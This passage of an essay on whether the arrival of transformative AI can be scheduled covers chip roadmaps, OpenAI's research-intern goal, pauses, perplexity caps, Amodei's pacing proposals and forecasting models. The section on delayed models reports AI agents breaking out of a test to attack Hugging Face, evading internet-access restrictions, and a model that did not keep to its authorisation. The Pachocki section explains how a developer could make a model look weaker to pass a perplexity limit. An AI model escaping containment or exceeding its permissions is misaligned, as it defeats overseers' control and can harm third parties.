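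A roadmap consisted largely of tables, with a column for each future year and a row for each quantity, such as the width of the smallest features on a chip. A cell was white if manufacturers already had a way to meet its target, yellow if they knew of a way but hadn't finished developing it, and red if nobody knew of one. Engineers called the red cells the "red brick wall", and researchers could see from them where new ideas were needed.

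The dates were useful because no company could make an advanced chip alone. A maker of lithography machines, which print patterns on silicon, has to start designing a machine years before selling it, and its customers can't use the machine if the right light-sensitive chemicals aren't ready. Shared dates let each supplier invest with the expectation that the others would be ready too.

Gordon Moore remarked in the 1990s that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. The roadmap may have sped the industry up. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the date for 180-nanometre features. Companies assumed that their rivals would meet the published date and tried to beat it. The 1997 edition brought the date forward to 1999, and manufacturers met it.

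But the targets were self-fulfilling only where engineers could find a way to meet them and companies would pay for it. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at about 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 and 29 gigahertz in 2016, but most never got far beyond 4 gigahertz because of the heat they produced. Later editions scheduled a move to larger silicon wafers for 2012, which never happened, largely because companies couldn't agree that it was worth the cost. The roadmap also can't have created the underlying trend, since chips had been improving for decades before the first edition.

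The last edition came out in 2016. By then, shrinking transistors had become extremely expensive and no longer brought the old gains in speed. Only four companies still made the most advanced logic chips, down from about nineteen in 2001, and they could deal directly with their suppliers instead of sharing plans with rivals. The targets had also lost much of their meaning, because names such as "7-nanometre" no longer referred to the size of anything on the chip.

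### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project had a schedule, a budget and government backing, but it still missed its main aims. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 and gave it ten years. The planners wanted computers that could reason, converse in ordinary language, and translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 percent accuracy. The hardware was to perform between 100 million and a billion logical inferences per second.

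The project spent over 50 billion yen, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. Its engineers built machines with hundreds of processors working in parallel and came close to the lower end of the speed target, but they did not produce the planned computers that could converse or translate. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become so fast that few customers wanted special hardware. In 1992 the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone.

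The engineers did best on the parts they roughly knew how to do, such as making a computer faster by adding processors. They didn't know how to get from fast inference to understanding language, but they planned as if the first would lead to the second. Fluent machine translation came more than twenty years later, from neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Anyone who schedules transformative AI by a model's loss similarly assumes that lowering the loss will bring the abilities people want. That assumption is safer now, because lower losses have already brought new abilities, but planners still can't predict which ones will come next.

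Even builders who know the steps of a project usually finish late. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that, in a database of more than 16,000 projects, about 47.9 percent kept to their budgets, 8.5 percent kept to both budget and schedule, and only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. If these figures all describe the same projects, about 39 percent kept to their budgets but finished late.

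The average cost overrun was 1 percent for solar farms, 73 percent for IT projects and 120 percent for nuclear power stations. The builders of a solar farm install the same panel thousands of times and quickly learn how long it takes. AI developers also do many training runs, but they change the methods and scale each time, so past runs are a weaker guide.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. These dates were partly a forecast and partly a schedule, because OpenAI was also deciding how much to spend on meeting them.

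On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had an intern, by which it meant a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview with Pachocki, had earlier described a more demanding version, in which the intern would tackle such tasks independently.

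The difference matters because the agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its staff used agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though researchers also had more chips. These figures suggest that researchers find agents useful, but they don't show that an agent can do several days' work. OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates, as judged by another AI agent, had generally risen since January.

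A month after the deadline, agents working without help still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to success rates OpenAI published in November. The definition of an intern includes tasks several times as long. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the improvement since March might come partly from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

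OpenAI probably met the September version of its goal, since human interns also need direction, but probably not the earlier version. The company chose the goal, defined it, collected the data and announced the result, so it could decide when it had succeeded.

The goal for March 2028 is even harder to check. OpenAI describes an automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The interview summary describes many agents working together on problems too large or complex for people. None of these descriptions includes a required level of performance. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely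 to be a single recognisable event. If so, OpenAI could reasonably announce success at many different times.

Another possible measure is who had the important ideas. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Credit for ideas is closer to what "researcher" means than the number of hours agents run, but it relies on people's memories of who thought of what. A better test for 2028 would fix the tasks and the pass mark beforehand and have an outside organisation such as METR mark the results.

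OpenAI controls its own staff and chips, but it says in the September post that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to fully automated self-improvement with aligned AI. It also promises to slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough, so it can't guarantee the date if it means to keep that promise.

### Decisions that delayed a model

Delaying a technology takes much less knowledge than scheduling it. A company can stop a training run without knowing what steps remain or which capabilities the next model would have.

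OpenAI paused development work several times in 2026. In July its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI discovered this, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September it stopped more work on its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

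OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions certainly changed the dates of particular models, but their effect on overall progress is less clear. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, at most seven weeks after they would have got GPT-6.1, and it had a lower loss than any model OpenAI had released before. Astra might have come sooner without the pauses, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

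Restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research, as figures from OpenAI illustrate. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, the company required researchers to run it in more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power they used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by another 59 percent. But they used 17 percent more on other models, which offset about 85 percent of that drop. These figures imply that the total computing power used for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 percent.

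OpenAI concludes that discussions about pace should also cover what developers do with computing power when new rules prevent them from using it as planned. A two-week pause on one model doesn't delay the arrival of transformative AI by two weeks, though the extra time for safety work may still be valuable.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In a post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers agree in advance on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they have reached a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He doesn't say what the first limit should be.

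Wissner-Gross wants to push compression further to reach the Singularity sooner, and Pachocki would use compression to decide when to stop. A limit of this kind doesn't fix a date. Suppose developers agreed on a limit of 0.70 and reached it in April 2027. They would have to stay there until somebody invented the new monitoring method, which might take six months or six years, so they couldn't say when progress would resume.

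Pachocki chose perplexity because it should remain informative even if AI does most of the research. He thinks an avalanche of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up. Limiting only computing power would miss much of this progress, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, makes the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, but isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

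Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field would agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks perplexity is a natural quantity to track and limit. Microsoft's Suleyman supported OpenAI's openness and called it a step toward coordinating the pace of development, but didn't commit Microsoft to a limit.

The most serious objection to a limit on perplexity is that developers also improve their models after pretraining, as OpenAI did with its early reasoning models. The limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into reasoning and reinforcement learning, much as OpenAI's researchers moved their work to other models when the company restricted Astra. Pachocki hasn't said what the "other measurements" in the proposal are, but they would have to cover improvements made after pretraining.

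Scores from companies that use different tokens are also hard to compare. Even if companies solved that problem, those close to a limit would want to report higher losses, although companies normally want their models to have low ones.

A developer could easily make a model score worse than it is capable of scoring. Suppose the model has a log-perplexity of 0.695, in natural logarithms, and the rules prohibit anything below 0.70. If the developer took 1 percent of the probability away from the model's predictions and spread it over random tokens, the score would rise by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to 0.705. The model would then appear to be within the limit, and the developer could undo the change after the test. Inspectors could detect this with full access to the model, but not from the scores alone.

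Other developers might not join. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models will accept such a cap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named a specific alternative measure. He adds that American securities law may prevent the company from publishing its losses so soon after its stock-market listing in November.

### Amodei's essays on pacing the frontier

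In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than developers can make them safe. He cites AI's growing part in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He would slow development mainly through outside inspection and legislation. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been little use, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. But he thinks an extra year or two now, before AI reaches critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

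He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access whether or not other companies did the same.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on November 30, 2026. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and set the pace of frontier development as a whole. To set that overall pace, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

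The limit on self-improvement is the most specific proposal. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would slow the feedback in which each generation of AI helps build the next, but it would not stop it, because the company could still use its older models for research.

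Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The company says no safety incident prompted the training delay.

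In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay two milestones. He gives the following median delays, assuming that developers apply the wait throughout the period in which AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
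|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic continues its research in the meantime, so the model it starts training in January will benefit from what its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model. These estimates are very uncertain.

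Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if six generations separate present models from a point of no return, the waits would add at most 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

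Others think Amodei goes too far. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can afford the costs of regulation more easily than newcomers, so the rules might protect Anthropic from competition. This worry is reasonable, although a rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier would not affect most newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

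In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is more concerned that the rules would be weak. He suspects that a determined company could game any requirement for risk reports. He also says that AI companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect commercial secrets.

### What one developer can control

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the smaller the gaps between developers, the less any one of them can slow the field by stopping. If the leader is g months ahead and stops for s months, while its nearest rival continues at the same pace, the pause delays the frontier by s or g months, whichever is smaller. A leader that is three months ahead can therefore delay the frontier by at most three months, even if it never resumes,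 and a developer in second place can't delay it by stopping.

In practice a leader may have somewhat more influence than this, since rivals copy its methods and might slow down if there were less to copy. The calculation still explains why the date can seem outside the control of people inside an AI company. Suppose five companies are within three months of each other. Each can truthfully say that stopping for a year would delay AI by at most three months, but if all five stopped, the delay would be a year.

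The same is true of countries. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is probably too short for the extra year or two he hopes for, even if every American company stopped together. He would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and try to prevent the theft of models, which might lengthen the lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires international coordination because the American lead is much shorter.

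A joint slowdown is legally harder to arrange than a joint effort to go faster. The chip makers' roadmap helped companies produce better products sooner, but companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their reasons. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) wrote *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* for lawyers dealing with this problem. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

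That support may not come soon. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call in September, but Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress, so they would need many Republican votes. Wiblin also reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

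Companies influence each other even without a law. Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI soon after Amodei promised them at Anthropic. Support for a slower pace was less specific, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next model.

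## How each view changes a forecast

Someone who believes the singularity will come from causes outside anyone's plan can still estimate its probability, as seismologists do for earthquakes. Someone who accepts the scheduling claim would instead calculate a date from the present level of AI, its rate of progress and a threshold. The same news would change these two kinds of forecast in very different ways.

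### Forecasting without a plan

The simplest model of an event that nobody can date assumes that, if the event hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance of happening each year. This chance is called the hazard rate. If it is 5 percent, the chance of ten years without the event is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that it happens within ten years is about 40 percent. If ten years pass without the event, the chance for the next ten is still about 40 percent.

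The most likely year in this model is always the next one. In the example, the event has a 5 percent chance of happening next year and a 4.75 percent chance the year after, because it can happen then only if it hasn't happened already. But the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened, is 13.5 years away. A forecaster can therefore name next year as the most likely one and still expect to wait more than a decade.

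Nobody knows the hazard rate for transformative AI. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating an unknown rate from past results. After n trials without a success, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed trial, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4 percent. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 12 percent.

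With no trials to go on, Laplace's rule absurdly implies that researchers had an even chance of succeeding in 1956, their first year. Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the method but chooses a more sensible starting point. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, Davidson treats the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sequence of trials. He sets the chance of success on the first trial by looking at other ambitious research goals.

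His central value for that chance is 1 in 300. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(300 + n), so 70 years of failure give 0.27 percent for the next year and 2.6 percent for the next ten. Laplace's rule gives 12 percent for the next ten years from the same record, nearly five times as much. Davidson's overall estimate, which combines several ways of counting trials, was about 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent under other reasonable assumptions.

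On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the approach useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of building AGI is or how likely it was to succeed. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as precise. But 70 years of failure don't justify certainty that AGI is either imminent or centuries away, and the method is still a useful check on people who are certain of either.

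Davidson also partly supports the scheduling claim. He considers counting trials by research effort or computing power instead of by years. If a trial is a 1 percent increase in all the research done so far, each doubling of research contains about 70 trials, whether the doubling takes two years or twenty. People can then raise the yearly chance of transformative AI by doing more research each year, but they can't choose which trial succeeds.

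### What the same news does to each forecast

The table compares the 5 percent hazard rate with a simple schedule in which AI becomes transformative when METR's time horizon reaches 2,000 hours. That is seven doublings away, or 2.5 years at 131 days per doubling.

| News | Constant hazard rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark record puts AI one doubling ahead of the trend | No change | The date comes 131 days sooner |
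| A year passes without progress | The chance for the next ten years is still 40 percent | The date moves at least a year later |
| A developer misses its target date | No change | The planner has to find out which number was wrong |

After a year without growth, a planner also has to decide whether the pace has changed. If she had estimated the pace from two years of steady growth, including the third year would raise the average doubling time to 197 days. The remaining seven doublings would then take 3.8 years, and the date would be about 2.3 years later than her first estimate. Under Laplace's rule, the same year lowers the chance of arrival in the next year only from 1/72 to 1/73.

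The planner learns much more from a missed target than someone using a hazard rate does. If developers didn't get the chips they were counting on, the schedule may only need a new start date. If they got the chips but the models didn't improve as expected, the assumed rate was wrong. If the models reached the threshold and the economy hardly changed, the threshold was wrong, and the planner has no date until she finds another threshold.

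In practice, forecasters combine these ways of thinking. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible. Because it didn't happen, the post lowers its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028. It also gives a reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033, since another year on METR's trend made the trend more believable, but doesn't consider this enough to outweigh the evidence against early automation.

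A forecaster can also combine the views by giving each model a weight and adjusting the weights according to how well each model predicted events. Davidson does this with competing versions of his own model. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the 5 percent hazard rate and a schedule with an 80 percent chance of arrival within three years. The chance of no arrival in that time is 86 percent under the hazard rate and 20 percent under the schedule. If three years pass without arrival, her weight on the schedule should fall from 50 percent to 19 percent.

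### An engineering forecast with a late date

Listing the engineering steps to transformative AI can make it seem further off, even though people who think of AI as an engineering project often expect it soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. They listed ten things that would have to happen and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

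| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 to do an hour of human work | 16% |
| Manufacturers build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI doesn't itself cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% |
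| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4 percent. Without the last five steps it would still be only 1.1 percent, so they aren't the main reason it is so low.

The arithmetic is correct if forecasters estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. People find this difficult because success at one step is evidence that the whole task is easier than they thought. Suppose AGI requires five steps and is equally likely to be easy, with a 90 percent chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 30 percent chance at each. Each step considered alone has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8 percent. But the true chance that all five succeed is 30 percent, because almost all the successes come from the easy case.

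Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this criticism and say they allowed for it, for instance by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster. They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. The steps would have to average about 79 percent each for the product to reach even 10 percent.

The 16 percent for cost is probably the most doubtful number. They estimated how much computation the human brain performs, allowed for AGI needing up to 10,000 times more or less than that, and expected chips to become at most about a hundred times more efficient within 15 years. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in 2026 came mostly from better methods, not better chips, so it doesn't refute their hardware forecast. But better methods can reduce the computation AI needs. Even if this step were certain, though,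 the probabilities would multiply to only 2.5 percent.

Their definition is also much stricter than the one most forecasters use. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, at large scale and at human cost or less, which is why they include robots. They wouldn't count AI that did most office work but couldn't fix a pipe, even if it changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

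The method is better for finding disagreements than for producing a final number. Two people who disagree about AGI can compare their tables and find that they differ mainly about robots. The method also shows that a planner who controls the research still doesn't control regulation or war.

### Whether forecasts have converged

If forecasters understood the path to transformative AI well, their dates should converge and shift less as they learned more. The AI Futures Project has published enough of its past forecasts to test this. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, and Eli Lifland gave the following median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The values up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row is based on *Q1 2026 Timelines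 Update* (2026), which says that both medians then moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The gap between their dates shrank from 31 years in 2021 to three in April 2025. They are colleagues who read the same evidence and discuss it with each other, so their convergence supports the scheduling claim less than agreement between strangers would. Since April 2025 their dates have also moved together, first several years later and then earlier again.

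In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates all coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows that year. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged in its subtitle, but 2027 was his mode, the single year he thought most likely.

This difference confused many reporters. When the group published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared its median dates with the old mode, and some presented Lifland's dates as Kokotajlo's. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent each to 2029 and 2030, and the rest to later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030, so a reader who compares one with the other will think she has changed her mind.

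There was also a real change, since the new forecasting model predicted automated coding three to five years later than the old one. In April 2026 the predicted dates became earlier, partly because newer AI models were improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. So roughly a third of the change in his date for automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, may have come from lowering the threshold.

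In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast dates hardly changed. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's site, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 from 25 to 23 percent.

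### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

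They had calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent. To use the model again, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's finding. They also tried simpler methods.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
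|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

These dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but they aren't independent estimates, because most of the methods depend on evidence from one company. An error in that evidence would move several dates at once. The earliest date also comes from a small part of a model that had just made a bad prediction. When the group required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the simulated dates moved later. The group investigated why its model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

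In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a main cause of faster progress, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If experimental computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. It probably did grow faster, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

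Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers as productive as they say. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. The median researcher at OpenAI would give up only 40 percent of their team to keep the latest models instead of using GPT-5.2, which he takes to imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total effect, as he partly concedes, because GPT-5.2 already helped researchers.

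The same November evidence therefore supports quite different dates. This makes it hard to schedule the arrival of transformative AI now, but it doesn't confirm the event view, which implies that a measurement at one company should hardly affect the forecast.

### Separating definitions from speed

Forecasts can differ because people expect different rates of progress or because they are forecasting different events. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, asks about both "weakly general AI" and a "first general AI system". In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the general system, which must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. About the same number of people answered each question, so the four-year gap probably comes mostly from the definitions.

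The Forecasting Research Institute did the opposite and asked different people the same question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its April and May survey, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median probability that AGI would exist before 2100 was 80 percent. Assuming AGI arrives before then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events.

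Someone who gave both median answers would think the overall chance of AGI reaches 50 percent only after 2050. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so a 50 percent chance overall by a given date requires a 62.5 percent chance by that date, assuming AGI does arrive this century.

Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected much faster progress than the panel did. In April 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to match top experts by about 2029, and Lifland by about 2033. Matching top experts is a higher standard than beating 90 percent of professionals, so the definitions can't explain why the panel's dates are so much later.

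Tadepalli's disagreement with the group combines both issues. He says METR's study is about automating AI research and doesn't show how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines often think this second stage will be slow, because AI would still need data from the rest of the world. They could accept that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 without changing their date for AGI.

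### Anthropic's forecast for 2026 or 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and carry out weeks-long tasks on its own. A company could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Redwood Research knows of no other AI company with an official date, according to its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

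Redwood Research's author turned this into a testable prediction. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do almost all AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He thought it had about a 6 percent chance of coming true.

He also worked out what would probably have to happen along the way. AI would complete most two-week engineering tasks at the company by June 2026 and most tasks lasting many months by September, and would automate research engineering by December. Progress seems to have been much slower. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35 percent of internal tasks that take people four to eight hours. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, so its agents may be better.

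But progress has also been faster than the author expected. He thought METR's 50 percent time horizon would reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that by May. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was a factor of about 2.

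By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's prediction was in doubt but not yet false. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the company, expects a later date. Speaking for himself, he told Palisade Research that he expected broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

Failure of the prediction would be weaker evidence against Anthropic's forecast than people may think. The Redwood Research author assumes that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50 percent, and his own estimate is 6 percent. If someone trusted both numbers equally, a failure would lower her trust in Anthropic's from 50 to 35 percent, because a prediction with a 50 percent chance fails half the time. A success would raise it to 89 percent.

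### Whether anyone would notice a warning

Vinge thought that the researchers who set off the singularity might not see it coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a similar idea in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without feeling foolish.

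Yudkowsky relied on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Seventy-five percent of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room ignored it. He expected AI researchers to behave like the people with the actors, each looking calm and taking the others' calm as a sign that there was no danger.

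He also argued that experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is, even when it is their own. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, but he produced one three years later.

Yudkowsky wrote before anyone published time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index, and before outside evaluators worked inside AI companies. These measures have alarmed some experts. Mother Jones reports that METR's report frightened people already worried about AI, including Kokotajlo, who called himself "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill huge numbers of people or overthrow the government.

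But a fire alarm has to work on people who aren't already worried. Most people in AI safety still thought such extreme risks were a few years away, and critics outside the field disputed many of the premises. METR's report came out while the midterm elections dominated American news, and Anthropic had removed the most important evidence. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the findings and thought others should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

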